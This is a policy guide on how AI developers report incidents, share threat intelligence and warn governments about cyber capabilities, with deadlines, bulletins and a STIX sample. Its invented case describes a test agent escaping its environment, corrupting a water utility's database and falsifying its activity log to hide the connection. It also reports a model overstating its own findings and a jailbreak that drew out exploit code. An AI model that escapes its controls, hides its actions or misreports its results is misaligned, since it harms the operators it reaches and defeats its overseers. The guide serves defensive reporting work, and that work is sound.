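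The evidence so far favours lower thresholds with lighter reports. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, the AI companies, their victims and government testers, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Those laws missed every well-known escape of 2026, so they have failed at their main task. Nobody has yet tried the broader version, though, so the Forum's prediction about it remains untested. Congress could settle the matter nationally, and Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, considers a federal reporting regime plausible. He argues that the recent failures were caused by faulty test environments, not by models outsmarting the people overseeing them, and that cybersecurity standards several years old would have prevented them. If he is right, the most useful reports would describe the test environment in detail,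 which the state laws don't require.

### From the first report to the last

A first report to an authority, like a notice to the public, has to separate what the company knows from what it is guessing, and three headings are enough to do this. "Confirmed" covers facts that somebody has checked, each with its source, such as a login at 22:40 UTC that appears in both the developer's log and the victim's. "Suspected" covers explanations that the investigators think likely, with their reasons. "Not known" lists the open questions, with the date by which the company expects to answer each one. This last list protects the company more than lawyers tend to expect, because an authority that has read "we don't yet know whether the agent copied any files" can't later complain that the company denied any were copied.

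The first line should name the duty under which the company is reporting. If the company is unsure whether the duty applies, it can add that by reporting it doesn't concede that it does. Adding this has no downside, and it lets the liaison err on the side of reporting when a definition is unclear.

The required content varies considerably by authority. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. A first report under the EU's Code covers much more: when the incident started and ended, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that it was involved, what the company has done and what it recommends the authorities do. An analysis of the causes can follow later. It is simplest to write the longer version once, as an internal master record, and copy each authority's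 report from it. Officials who compare two inconsistent reports may suspect concealment even if the cause was a copying error.

Operators can voluntarily report an incident to CISA through an online form, which the agency revised in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). Anyone can file it without signing in, and CISA estimates that it takes 30 minutes, including the time to gather the facts. People who sign in with a work email address can save a draft, follow the report's progress and send more information later, so a liaison should set up the account in advance. CISA still accepts reports by email.

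The form has questions on whether the incident involved malware, hacking techniques, attempts to trick people, or an insider. None of these describes an AI agent that acted without anyone's instruction, though "hacking techniques" will often be the closest. The liaison should state early in the description that an AI agent carried out the intrusion and name the developer, if known. CISA compares reports to find related attacks, and without these details it might treat two utilities attacked by the same agent on the same night as unrelated victims. The liaison should include personal details only if they are needed to understand the incident. After the main report, the liaison submits any file containing malicious code through a separate form, using the incident number CISA has assigned.

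Each regime sets its own schedule for updates. Under the Code, a developer with an unresolved incident reports again at least every four weeks and sends the final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under NIS2, an operator must send a final report within a month of the notification, or a progress report if the incident is still going on. A listed company that lacked some facts for its first SEC filing must add them within four business days of getting them.

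If an official could act on a mistake in a statement, the company should correct it without waiting for the next scheduled update. Every correction should include how the company found the error. The company should send it to every authority that received the old statement and to the affected parties, so the liaison should keep a list of who got which version.

Arnold and Llerena's questions about Hugging Face are a useful guide for the final report. How hard was it to escape from the test environment? What instructions and incentives had the researchers given the agents? How did the model differ from the public version? How long did it take to detect the escape, and then to regain control? Had anyone seen similar behaviour before? When did the company alert those affected? What will change before the tests resume? The state laws require almost none of this, but a developer that answers these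 questions in its report will avoid most follow-up letters.

### One incident and its calendar

The following case is invented. Example AI, a publicly listed Californian developer that has signed the EU's Code, is testing an agent in January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws apply. The agent escapes the test environment and reaches a company that runs waterworks in Belgium and Ohio from a single scheduling server.

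| Time (UTC) | What happens | Which duty it starts | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 12 January, 22:40 | The agent logs in to the server and corrupts the database. The pumps keep running, but repair crews lose their work orders | None, because nobody knows | |
| Wednesday 13 January, 06:30 | The water company's staff find the damage and a foreign login, and conclude that the disruption is severe | NIS2 early warning | Thursday 14 January, 06:30 |
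| | | NIS2 notification | Saturday 16 January, 06:30 |
| | | CIRCIA, if the rule were in force | Saturday 16 January, 06:30 |
| Wednesday 13 January, 15:00 | The water company rings Example AI, whose engineers match the login to their test | White House demand | "Immediately" |
| | | EU Code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | Monday 18 January |
| Friday 15 January, 10:00 | Engineers discover that the agent had falsified its activity log to hide the connection. Safety staff conclude that this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | New York and Illinois | Monday 18 January, 10:00 |
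| | | California | Saturday 30 January |
| Friday 15 January, 20:00 | Executives decide that the incident is material to investors | SEC filing | Friday 22 January |

The water company has the earliest deadline, although it did nothing wrong. Its early warning must state, where applicable, whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. It can't answer either question properly until it knows that the intruder was a test agent. After the call on Wednesday afternoon, it has fifteen and a half hours left. Example AI's liaison can help most by sending a written summary that evening for the water company to attach to its warning.

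Two parts of the calendar depend on disputable judgements. If the damage to the database turned out to be a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, the Code would allow two days instead of five, and Example AI would have to report by 15:00 on Friday. If nobody knows by then whether the backups work, it makes sense to report on Friday anyway and describe their state as unknown.

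It is harder to tell when the deadlines start under the state laws. Example AI counts from Friday morning, when it found the falsified log. An official in New York might count from Wednesday afternoon, reasoning that an agent that had got past the developer's controls already gave reason to suspect deception. New York's 72 hours would then end on Saturday at 15:00, and California's 15 days on Thursday 28 January. A cautious liaison works to the earlier dates and records why the company believed the later ones applied.

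Monday 18 January is Martin Luther King Jr. Day, a federal holiday. It doesn't count as a business day for the SEC deadline, so a decision on Friday the 15th makes the filing due on Friday the 22nd. New York's deadline is counted in hours, including those on holidays, so that report is due on the holiday morning, perhaps when the lawyer who has to approve it is away.

Reporting continues long after the first week. If the water company files its notification on 16 January, its final report is due on 16 February. If Example AI reports to the AI Office on 15 January, it must send an update by 12 February. If it then resolves the incident on 5 March, its final report is due by 4 May. If the corrupted work orders contained customers' names, the water company may also have to notify a data protection authority.

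A small change in the facts would remove many of the reporting deadlines. If the agent had left its log alone, the state laws would probably not have applied, although the damage in Belgium and Ohio would have been the same. The White House demand and key practice 9 might have been all that still applied if a gateway had blocked the agent on Tuesday night, and neither has an enforceable deadline.

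### What each report is for

Keeping track of these deadlines is tiresome, and the AI rules add only a little to an existing problem. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) cites the US government's count of 13 forms and 10 websites for reporting cyber incidents to federal agencies. Of 22 agencies with reporting requirements, only three accept another agency's form. State breach laws and foreign rules add further requirements, including India's six-hour deadline. *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026) describes similar complaints from representatives of three infrastructure sectors, who told Congress's audit office that conflicting and redundant rules made their work much harder.

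The usual remedy is to align the forms. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into making the CIRCIA rule fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Healey thinks such efforts will fail until governments work out why they want each report. An agency should first name the decision or action each report is for, then set its deadline and fields accordingly.

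His argument sorts the notices in the invented case fairly well. To warn other waterworks about the agent, CISA and the Belgian authorities need its addresses and method within hours, but they don't need an explanation of the cause. To judge whether Example AI's tests are safe, the AI Office needs to know the cause, the test set-up and the planned repairs, and a good answer in six weeks is more useful than a poor one in two days. Investors need to know what the incident will cost. One form could hardly serve all three readers, but the notices could share a first page with the date, the parties, the systems and a contact.

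By the same argument, California's rule is weak. Its 15-day deadline is too long for a warning and too short for a full investigation, and it requires too few facts for either. The best defence of the rule is that the state learns of the event and can ask for more. The White House demand is weaker still. Reporting "immediately" makes sense if officials mean to warn potential victims or protect government systems, but the statement doesn't specify which facts would help them do either.

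This is harder to apply to frontier AI. An agency can name the decision that a ransomware report will inform because it has seen thousands of cases. Arnold and Llerena want AI reports partly to reveal events that nobody expected, and an official can't list in advance the fields needed to describe them. "To learn what is going wrong" is still a stated purpose, though a loose one, and it calls for regular, short, open-ended descriptions that somebody reads. Arnold and Llerena add that if the information stays in a state agency with little authority, reporting brings most of the burden and little of the benefit, and that some state laws restrict what the agency can share about developers' internal use of models.

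A liaison can use the same test without waiting for governments. Beside each entry in the calendar, the liaison writes what the recipient could do with the report and by when. If the recipient could warn others that night, the liaison should telephone before filing the form. If nobody can think of a use for the report, the company still files on time but includes only what the law requires, and the engineers return to examining the logs.

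## Sharing threat intelligence with other developers and with government

When a developer closes a criminal's account, the criminal can open one with another developer the same afternoon. The second developer has to detect the misuse on its own unless the first shares what it learned. Usually no law requires such sharing, so it depends on whether rival companies trust each other and whether their lawyers are comfortable with the information being shared.

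### What a developer can and cannot see

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code. It spent ten days mapping what it judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. In its November account, Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion campaign. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that Anthropic's own monitoring found the attack, and cites this as a reason for AI companies and government to share threat intelligence.

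A developer's records can link accounts through payments, contact details and network addresses. They also show when requests arrive faster than a person could type them. If an attacker asks the model for help with each stage of an attack, from researching a target to sorting the stolen data, the developer can use its records to follow the attack through those stages. A victim normally sees only the stage that reaches its own network.

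The developer sees much less of an attack's results. Its logs show that the model produced a password, but not that a bank's server accepted it. In the 2025 campaign, the model often overstated its findings and its reports sometimes included passwords that didn't work, so the logs were unreliable even where they recorded success. Anthropic reported a small number of successful intrusions, but a developer often needs the victim's help to confirm that an intrusion succeeded. It also can't see what an attacker does after switching to a model with downloadable weights and running it on a private machine. The name and payment card on an account may be stolen.

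Security firms and governments can fill some of these gaps. A security firm can match a server address with break-ins it has investigated for other clients. A government can compare the case with secret intelligence, compel a hosting company to hand over records, and reach victims abroad through its counterparts there. In November the Super Intelligence Force discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes. Developers could use those reports to learn which attacks succeeded, but only if somebody passes them on.

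### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The best-documented channel between developers is the voluntary agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's member firms signed in March 2025. All six members take part. As the Frontier Model Forum describes it, members can share three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws in frontier models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
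- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them, including who is behind an attempt and what traces it leaves
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to carry out cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

Recipients may use the material for nine purposes: threat detection, safe model development, incident response, model evaluations, safeguards, safety research, internal safety guidance, monitoring, and finding weaknesses in their own systems. For example, they may generate training data from it to close a known safety gap, but not to make a product more attractive to customers. This limit matters because a developer that describes a jailbreak is telling its competitors about a weakness in its own system.

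In the invented case of the water company, Monday's blocked attempt on the gateway fits easily under autonomous action. Ordinary crime is harder to fit into the categories. Someone who uses a model to rob a freight company has attacked the company rather than the model, so the case isn't clearly a "threat" in the Forum's sense. It would qualify if the criminal had used a new jailbreak or the model had shown a new hacking ability. The Forum probably wants cases of ordinary crime too, since the permitted uses include profiling attackers, but a member's liaison should settle this before an urgent case arises.

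Almost a year into the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had supported efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. It planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

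Neither the update nor the Forum's May 2026 brief reports how many items members shared, how quickly they shared them, or whether all six contributed, and neither gives an example of an attack that sharing stopped. Some secrecy is unavoidable because attackers would want the jailbreak collection, but publishing the number of bulletins and the typical delay would reveal very little. A good test would be whether the first developer to see one of the escapes of summer 2026 warned the others, and how soon. Until the Forum publishes this kind of information, outsiders have only its word that the first year went well.

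### Sharing with government

The main written guide to sharing with the US government is the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published in January 2025 after testing a draft in its second tabletop exercise. It is meant for AI providers, developers and adopters, a group far larger than six companies. It has checklists of what to send CISA about an incident or a flaw in an AI system, and explains how the agency may analyse the material and pass it on. Like the Forum's agreement, it is voluntary. The main difference is that a Forum member knows which companies will receive its information and what they may do with it, while an organisation that writes to CISA relies on the agency to choose the recipients, within the limits set by the message's label.

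It is unclear how far the playbook reflects current practice. CISA has moved the press release announcing it to an archive of material that "may not reflect current policy or programs", but there is no public sign that CISA has withdrawn or updated the playbook itself. A liaison can still use the checklists but should first confirm that the contact details work.

The agency may also have less to offer in return. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had been missing from public discussion of the Super Intelligence Force, and that experts thought the Force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without it. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, said CISA was sending fewer alerts because of cuts to its staff and funding, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing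 law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

The government's planned information sharing centre for AI, the AI-ISAC, does not seem to exist yet. The White House called for it in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's AI centre, now CAISI, were to set it up. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). By early December there was no public sign of a launch.

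Confusingly, an organisation called the AI-ISAC does exist. The press release *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches* (EIN Presswire, 2025) announced a private body of that name at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. A liaison invited to join "the AI-ISAC" should ask who runs it.

Some people doubt that a new centre is needed. IT-ISAC argues for using existing sector centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee in June that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than starting new institutions. Both have an interest in the answer, since IT-ISAC is an existing centre and Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum. But the point about speed is a good one, because the government's centre was still under discussion more than six months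 after the White House called for it. However, no existing channel clearly brings together all the main developers, their victims and the government.

Other organisations have been adding channels. In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). The Center for Internet Security (2026) began a cyber-defence pilot with OpenAI and the ISAC for state and local governments. Gold Eagle, a separate federal clearinghouse, now handles software flaws that AI models find (*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026). A small developer can't follow all of these and will have to choose the one or two whose members could act on its findings.

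Companies also disagree about whether government should take part. TeleInfoToday (2026) reports that large US telecom companies have set up a private ISAC that bars government agencies from its internal channels, because some of the companies hesitated to share confidential findings through the older centre inside CISA. This may make companies more candid early in an investigation. But somebody then has to decide when to tell the government, and a private group with no rule for this may decide too late.

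### Legal protection, until 11 December

American companies that share threat intelligence rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called "CISA 2015", which is separate from the agency CISA. The Act protects them from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with each other or the federal government. In return, they must remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to the threat.

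The Act first expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). A bulletin sent on Monday 7 December therefore has the Act's protection, but one sent a week later may not. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend the protection through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

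Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal of the Act. He wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's top Democrat, has proposed two bills to extend the Act for ten years, one of which would also have covered an earlier lapse retroactively. A liaison shouldn't count on a long extension or retroactive cover, so the company's lawyers should decide now what it may share during a lapse, and with whom. A confidentiality agreement can replace some of the lost protection, but private companies can't exempt themselves from antitrust law by contract.

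The uncertainty seems to have done modest damage so far. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organisations from starting or expanding it. He leads a group whose members already share, so he is better placed to see changes in existing sharing than to see this discouragement. The discouragement could matter more for AI, because many of the companies that should be sharing are new to it.

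Even while in force, the Act fits AI imperfectly. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what AI developers need but would like Congress to add distillation attacks, in which someone trains a rival model on the outputs of a developer's model without permission. The Act was written for attacks on computer systems and excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, and a distiller who pays for every request may have done little more than break those terms.

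Distillation also raises the hardest competition-law questions. To show that a group of accounts belongs to a distiller, a developer may need to reveal how much those accounts bought and what they used the model for. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that existing guidance leaves firms at legal risk if the information they share reveals business details or could affect prices, and that this has made AI companies cautious about sharing. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on antitrust and export control law.

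Until that guidance comes, a cautious liaison can share server addresses and request patterns but leave out prices, revenue and customer lists. Each company should also decide alone whether to close an account, because an agreement between competitors to refuse a customer is legally far riskier than a warning that lets each company decide for itself.

The Act partly addresses the Forum's worry that sharing will trigger a reporting duty. It bars federal and state authorities from using the indicators a company gives the federal government to regulate that company's lawful activities. But reporting duties usually depend on the event and on when the company knew about it, so sending a bulletin doesn't usually create a duty, though it can prove when the company knew. The liaison should therefore check the reporting calendar before sending the bulletin, and file any urgent report at the same time.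 Uncertainty about whether a duty applies shouldn't delay sharing the addresses that other companies need to block.

### From raw finding to shared bulletin

Suppose that on Tuesday 17 November 2026, Example AI's monitoring flags three accounts. Their users have asked the model to write emails that imitate a freight-booking service and to sort what look like stolen passwords. One user has pasted in a list of 14 freight companies.

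The analysts first need to rule out an innocent explanation, because security firms send imitation emails to test their clients' staff. Asking the account holders would alert them if they are criminals, so the liaison instead calls one of the freight companies on a verified number and asks whether it has hired anyone to run such a test. It hasn't, and its administrator finds that a stranger logged in on Monday with an employee's password. The liaison has now confirmed the misuse and learned that at least one attack worked, and warns the other 13 companies.

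With 14 companies at risk, it is better for Example AI to save the records, warn other developers and close the accounts an hour later than to leave the accounts open for a few days to learn more about their users. The warning means other developers will be watching when the criminals look for another model.

The liaison next removes whatever the recipients don't need:

| Raw finding | In the bulletin | Reason |
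|---|---|---|
| Names and email addresses on the accounts | Left out | They may belong to people whose identities the criminals stole |
| Card number | "The accounts shared a payment source" | The card company and the police can use the number; other developers don't need it |
| Full text of the requests | A two-line summary | It contains employees' passwords and would help imitators |
| The 14 company names | "14 freight companies in two countries" | Each company can decide whether to identify itself |
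| The rule that flagged the accounts | Left out | It is proprietary, and a leak would help criminals avoid it |
| The criminals' server address and web domain | Included, with dates | Recipients can search for them |

Sharing the card number as a "hash", a scrambled form that lets another developer check for a match without seeing the number, gives it little protection. A typical card number has 16 digits, of which the first six identify the issuer and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. Someone who knows the issuer therefore has only 10⁹ numbers to try, and an ordinary graphics card can hash that many within seconds.

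The bulletin should give a separate level of confidence for each conclusion. Three accounts that share a payment card, a server and whole passages of text very probably belong to the same people, but those links are little evidence of their motive and no evidence of their nationality. A single "high confidence" at the top would also cover any conclusions about motive and nationality.

Then comes the Traffic Light Protocol. The current version has five labels:

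- TLP:RED is for the named recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT allows sharing within the recipient's organisation, with those who need to know.
- TLP:AMBER also allows sharing with the organisation's clients who need to know.
- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the wider community, but not on public channels.
- TLP:CLEAR has no limit.

People new to the system tend to choose a label that is too strict. A security manager who receives the server address under TLP:RED can't give it to the engineer who maintains the block list, so the warning is useless. In this case, the liaison writes two versions. Other developers get one marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT, because it describes how the criminals used the model. CISA and the freight sector's ISAC get a shorter one marked TLP:GREEN, with the address, the domain and advice for staff. The liaison also asks the hosting company to take down the server and the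 registrar to take down the domain.

The developers' version might read:

> **TLP:AMBER+STRICT**
> **Bulletin EX-31, Wednesday 18 November 2026, 12:00 UTC**
> **Password theft from freight companies, using our model**
>
> From 9 to 17 November, three accounts used our model to write emails imitating a freight-booking service and to sort stolen passwords. Their targets were 14 freight companies in two countries. One company has confirmed an unauthorised login. We don't yet know about the others.
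>
> We have high confidence that the same people ran all three accounts, which shared a payment source, a server and passages of text. We have moderate confidence that they want money. We have no view on where they are.
>
> - **Server:** 198.51.100.23, in use 9 to 17 November
> - **Domain:** booking.example.net, registered 8 November
>
> A STIX file is attached.
>
> We will close the accounts at 13:00 UTC today, so the people behind them may turn to your service next. Please search for this server from 1 November onwards and tell us by Friday what you find, even if it is nothing. Please also check each match by hand before closing an account.
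>
> Dana Reyes, security liaison, Example AI. Call our published security number and quote EX-31.

STIX, short for Structured Threat Information Expression, is a standard format that lets security software read the indicators without anyone retyping them. The entry for the server, shortened to its main lines, would look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "name": "Server used in password theft from freight companies",
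  "pattern": "[ipv4-addr:value = '198.51.100.23']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-11-09T00:00:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-12-18T00:00:00Z",
  "confidence": 85
}
```

The entry has an end date because rented addresses pass to new users. Confidence runs from 0 to 100, and 85 corresponds to "high" on one of the standard's scales. The example omits a line that would refer to the TLP label. The format works well for addresses, domains and files, but its core has no field designed for a pattern of requests to an AI model, so the written bulletin is still necessary.

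The liaison should think hard before sending such a pattern, because it can return mostly false matches. Suppose it matches nine of the criminals' ten accounts at another developer, but also one in every 100,000 ordinary accounts. If that developer has 40 million accounts, the search returns 9 real matches and 400 false ones, so only about 2 percent are real. At half an hour each, checking them takes more than 200 hours. Requiring the server address as well would probably cut the list to a handful. If a developer sends several such patterns in a month, recipients will stop reading them. This is a good reason to follow Meserole, who urged Congress to favour "signal rather than volume".

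The replies are part of the intelligence, so the liaison logs who received each version, when they confirmed it and what they found. Suppose by Friday one of five developers has found four more accounts, three have found nothing and one hasn't answered. The ISAC reports two more victims. The hosting company points out that 300 unrelated websites share the server, so any freight company that blocked the address has cut itself off from all of them. Within the same hour, the liaison sends a correction to everyone who received either version, telling them to block the domain instead, and marks the STIX entry as revoked. The liaison also telephones the developer that didn't answer, because nobody there may have read the bulletin.

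### What public misuse reports are good for

Developers also publish accounts of misuse, which reach far more people but usually contain less that a defender can use. Several security researchers criticised Anthropic's November 2025 report because it gave no server addresses, domains or file fingerprints. Without these, administrators at companies other than the roughly 30 targets couldn't search their logs for signs of the campaign. Outside experts also couldn't check Anthropic's estimate of how much the AI had done.

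Leaving out the indicators is partly defensible. Anthropic wrote that it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so people who needed the indicators may have received them privately. State-backed groups also tend to replace their servers once they know someone has noticed them, but that is a better reason to delay publishing the indicators than to omit them. A developer could send them privately on the first day and publish them a month or two later, when secrecy has little value but administrators can still check old logs.

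Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, and corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders did not have the logs, so they had no way to find such an error.

Influence operations, in which someone covertly tries to sway public opinion, need a different kind of report. OpenAI has published reports on such campaigns since 2024. In such a campaign, someone might use a model to forge a "leaked" document and write articles about it under invented journalists' names, then place the articles with real news sites.

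Here too the developer sees the drafts but not their effect, which mainly editors and social media companies can see. The useful indicators are the names of invented journalists, the websites and the forged documents. Publishing works better for these than for a spy's server address, because a newspaper editor with no connection to an ISAC can search the archive for a name.

The private channels are less suited to influence operations, which don't obviously fall within the Forum's three categories. The 2015 Act protects sharing information about threats to computer systems, and a forged document isn't such a threat. Reporting influence operations to the government also runs into the dispute over officials asking companies to remove speech, which has held up the Act's renewal. A developer's liaison can still give an election authority or a foreign ministry the evidence that a document is forged.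 Sending the same evidence to the outlets that published the document, and letting them decide whether to remove anything, is safer.

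## Warning of new cyber capabilities and of flaws that AI models find

Threat intelligence mostly concerns attackers who have already acted. A developer can also learn of a danger before anyone has exploited it, either because tests show that a new model is much better at hacking than the last one or because the model has found a flaw in software that other people depend on. The liaison tells government about the model's abilities and tells the software's maintainers about the flaw. Both warnings need careful handling because attackers could use them too.

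### Testing agreements with the NIST centre

American developers mainly warn their government about a new model through voluntary testing agreements with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now CAISSI). The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and the centre later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026.

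Developers often give the centre a version of the model with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This lets evaluators measure capabilities that the safeguards might otherwise hide. Staff from other agencies may take part, some testing can happen in classified settings, and a group of specialists from across government provides feedback. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. The agreements also cover models already on sale, so some of these evaluations may have come too late to serve as a warning.

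The evaluators run the tests, and the liaison has to get them what they need: access to the model with and without its safeguards, the developer's own results, the planned release date and an engineer who answers questions. The results are most useful when they compare the new model with the previous one. A report could say, for example, that the new model completed seven of ten intrusion exercises where the previous one completed two, that each success cost about $400 in computing, and that nobody has yet tried the new model against a network with active defenders. Those details give an official more to act on than a phrase like "highly capable at cyber tasks".

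In return, the developer should get findings early enough to fix its safeguards before release. Everyone else gets less information than before, because officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

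### The executive order and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed that order, number 14409, on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, gives the main decision to the director of the NSA, who determines when a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The benchmark for that decision is classified. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST, and the order doesn't mention the testing centre at all. A department spokesperson declined to tell Axios why.

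The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model in development is "covered" and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. They can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

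The 30 days are counted back from release to the trusted partners, which may come well before release to the public. Suppose a developer plans to give partners a model on 1 March 2027 and to start selling it to the public on 29 March. Government access could start on 30 January, 58 days before the public launch. A liaison who counted back from the public launch would offer access on 27 February, only two days before the partners get the model. The question of whether the model is covered has to be raised even earlier, and the order sets no deadline for answering it.

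Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using this part of it to create a compulsory licence. But Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, as saying of the designation: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The NSA has to share its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how close its model came to the threshold.

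Officials finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August and briefed selected companies three days later. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished on 10 September. What outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. They told Axios that:

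- the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either
- it excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download
- during the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it
- officials from several agencies carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.

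Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. That makes the results more relevant to the product people will use, but it leaves little time for repairs. If evaluators find a serious weakness on day 25, the developer must fix it in five days or postpone the release. A liaison can reduce this risk by offering an earlier version informally, under the existing testing agreement, and using the 30 days to check what changed.

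Secrecy also causes more ordinary problems. Axios reported that the White House didn't let companies scan or photograph the final text, so their staff rely largely on memory. Sources said it was still unclear how to approach the government or who would review a model. A liaison who attends such a briefing should write down the procedure the same day and ask an official to correct the note. Semafor pointed out that companies that weren't invited could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. Nolan (2026), in a Fortune newsletter, relayed critics' fears that Washington was quietly deciding who gets a head start.

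The government has good reason to keep the benchmark itself secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign service could learn what the NSA considers dangerous. But it could publish a telephone number, a submission form and a deadline for replies without revealing anything about the tests. In a separate voluntary accord, six of the companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The audits may make the companies' safety work a little easier to check.

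### The dispute over Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different power to stop a model already on sale. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. US and British government testers had helped attack the safeguards before the launch. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

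Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company worked out that the cause was a jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon, which got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including a Chinese one, had found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same code.

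The government's complaint was partly about how Anthropic responded to the problem. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and described a loss of trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this jailbreak added little danger, but they don't show whether the company took officials' concerns seriously enough. Outsiders can't settle that question, because the official was unnamed and the company was defending its product.

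The two sides spent just over two weeks reviewing the evidence. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stopped harmless coding work more often. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. According to DW, OpenAI was also asked that month to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

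The first practical lesson is that a liaison should be able to find out within hours whether models that are already available can do the same thing. This requires a set of older and rival models on which engineers can immediately try a reported jailbreak. The liaison also needs an agreed government contact who can explain an order and receive the results, including outside working hours. A list of customers that are verified American organisations would also help. With one, a developer might have preserved a hospital's or a bank's access under an order that applied only to foreigners, provided that those customers could control which of their staff used the model.

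Anthropic drew a further conclusion, that companies and governments need a common scale for jailbreaks, like the one that security teams use for software flaws. It proposed four criteria and began drafting a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do something that existing tools, including weaker models, can't |
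| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try, without skilled prompting |
| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known |

The Fable 5 case shows why the criteria need separate scores. By Anthropic's account, the technique gave almost no capability gain and applied narrowly. But almost anyone could use it, since it consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. An official who looked mainly at how easy the technique was would have been more alarmed than an engineer who looked at the gain. With a shared scale, they could at least have seen on the first day where they disagreed.

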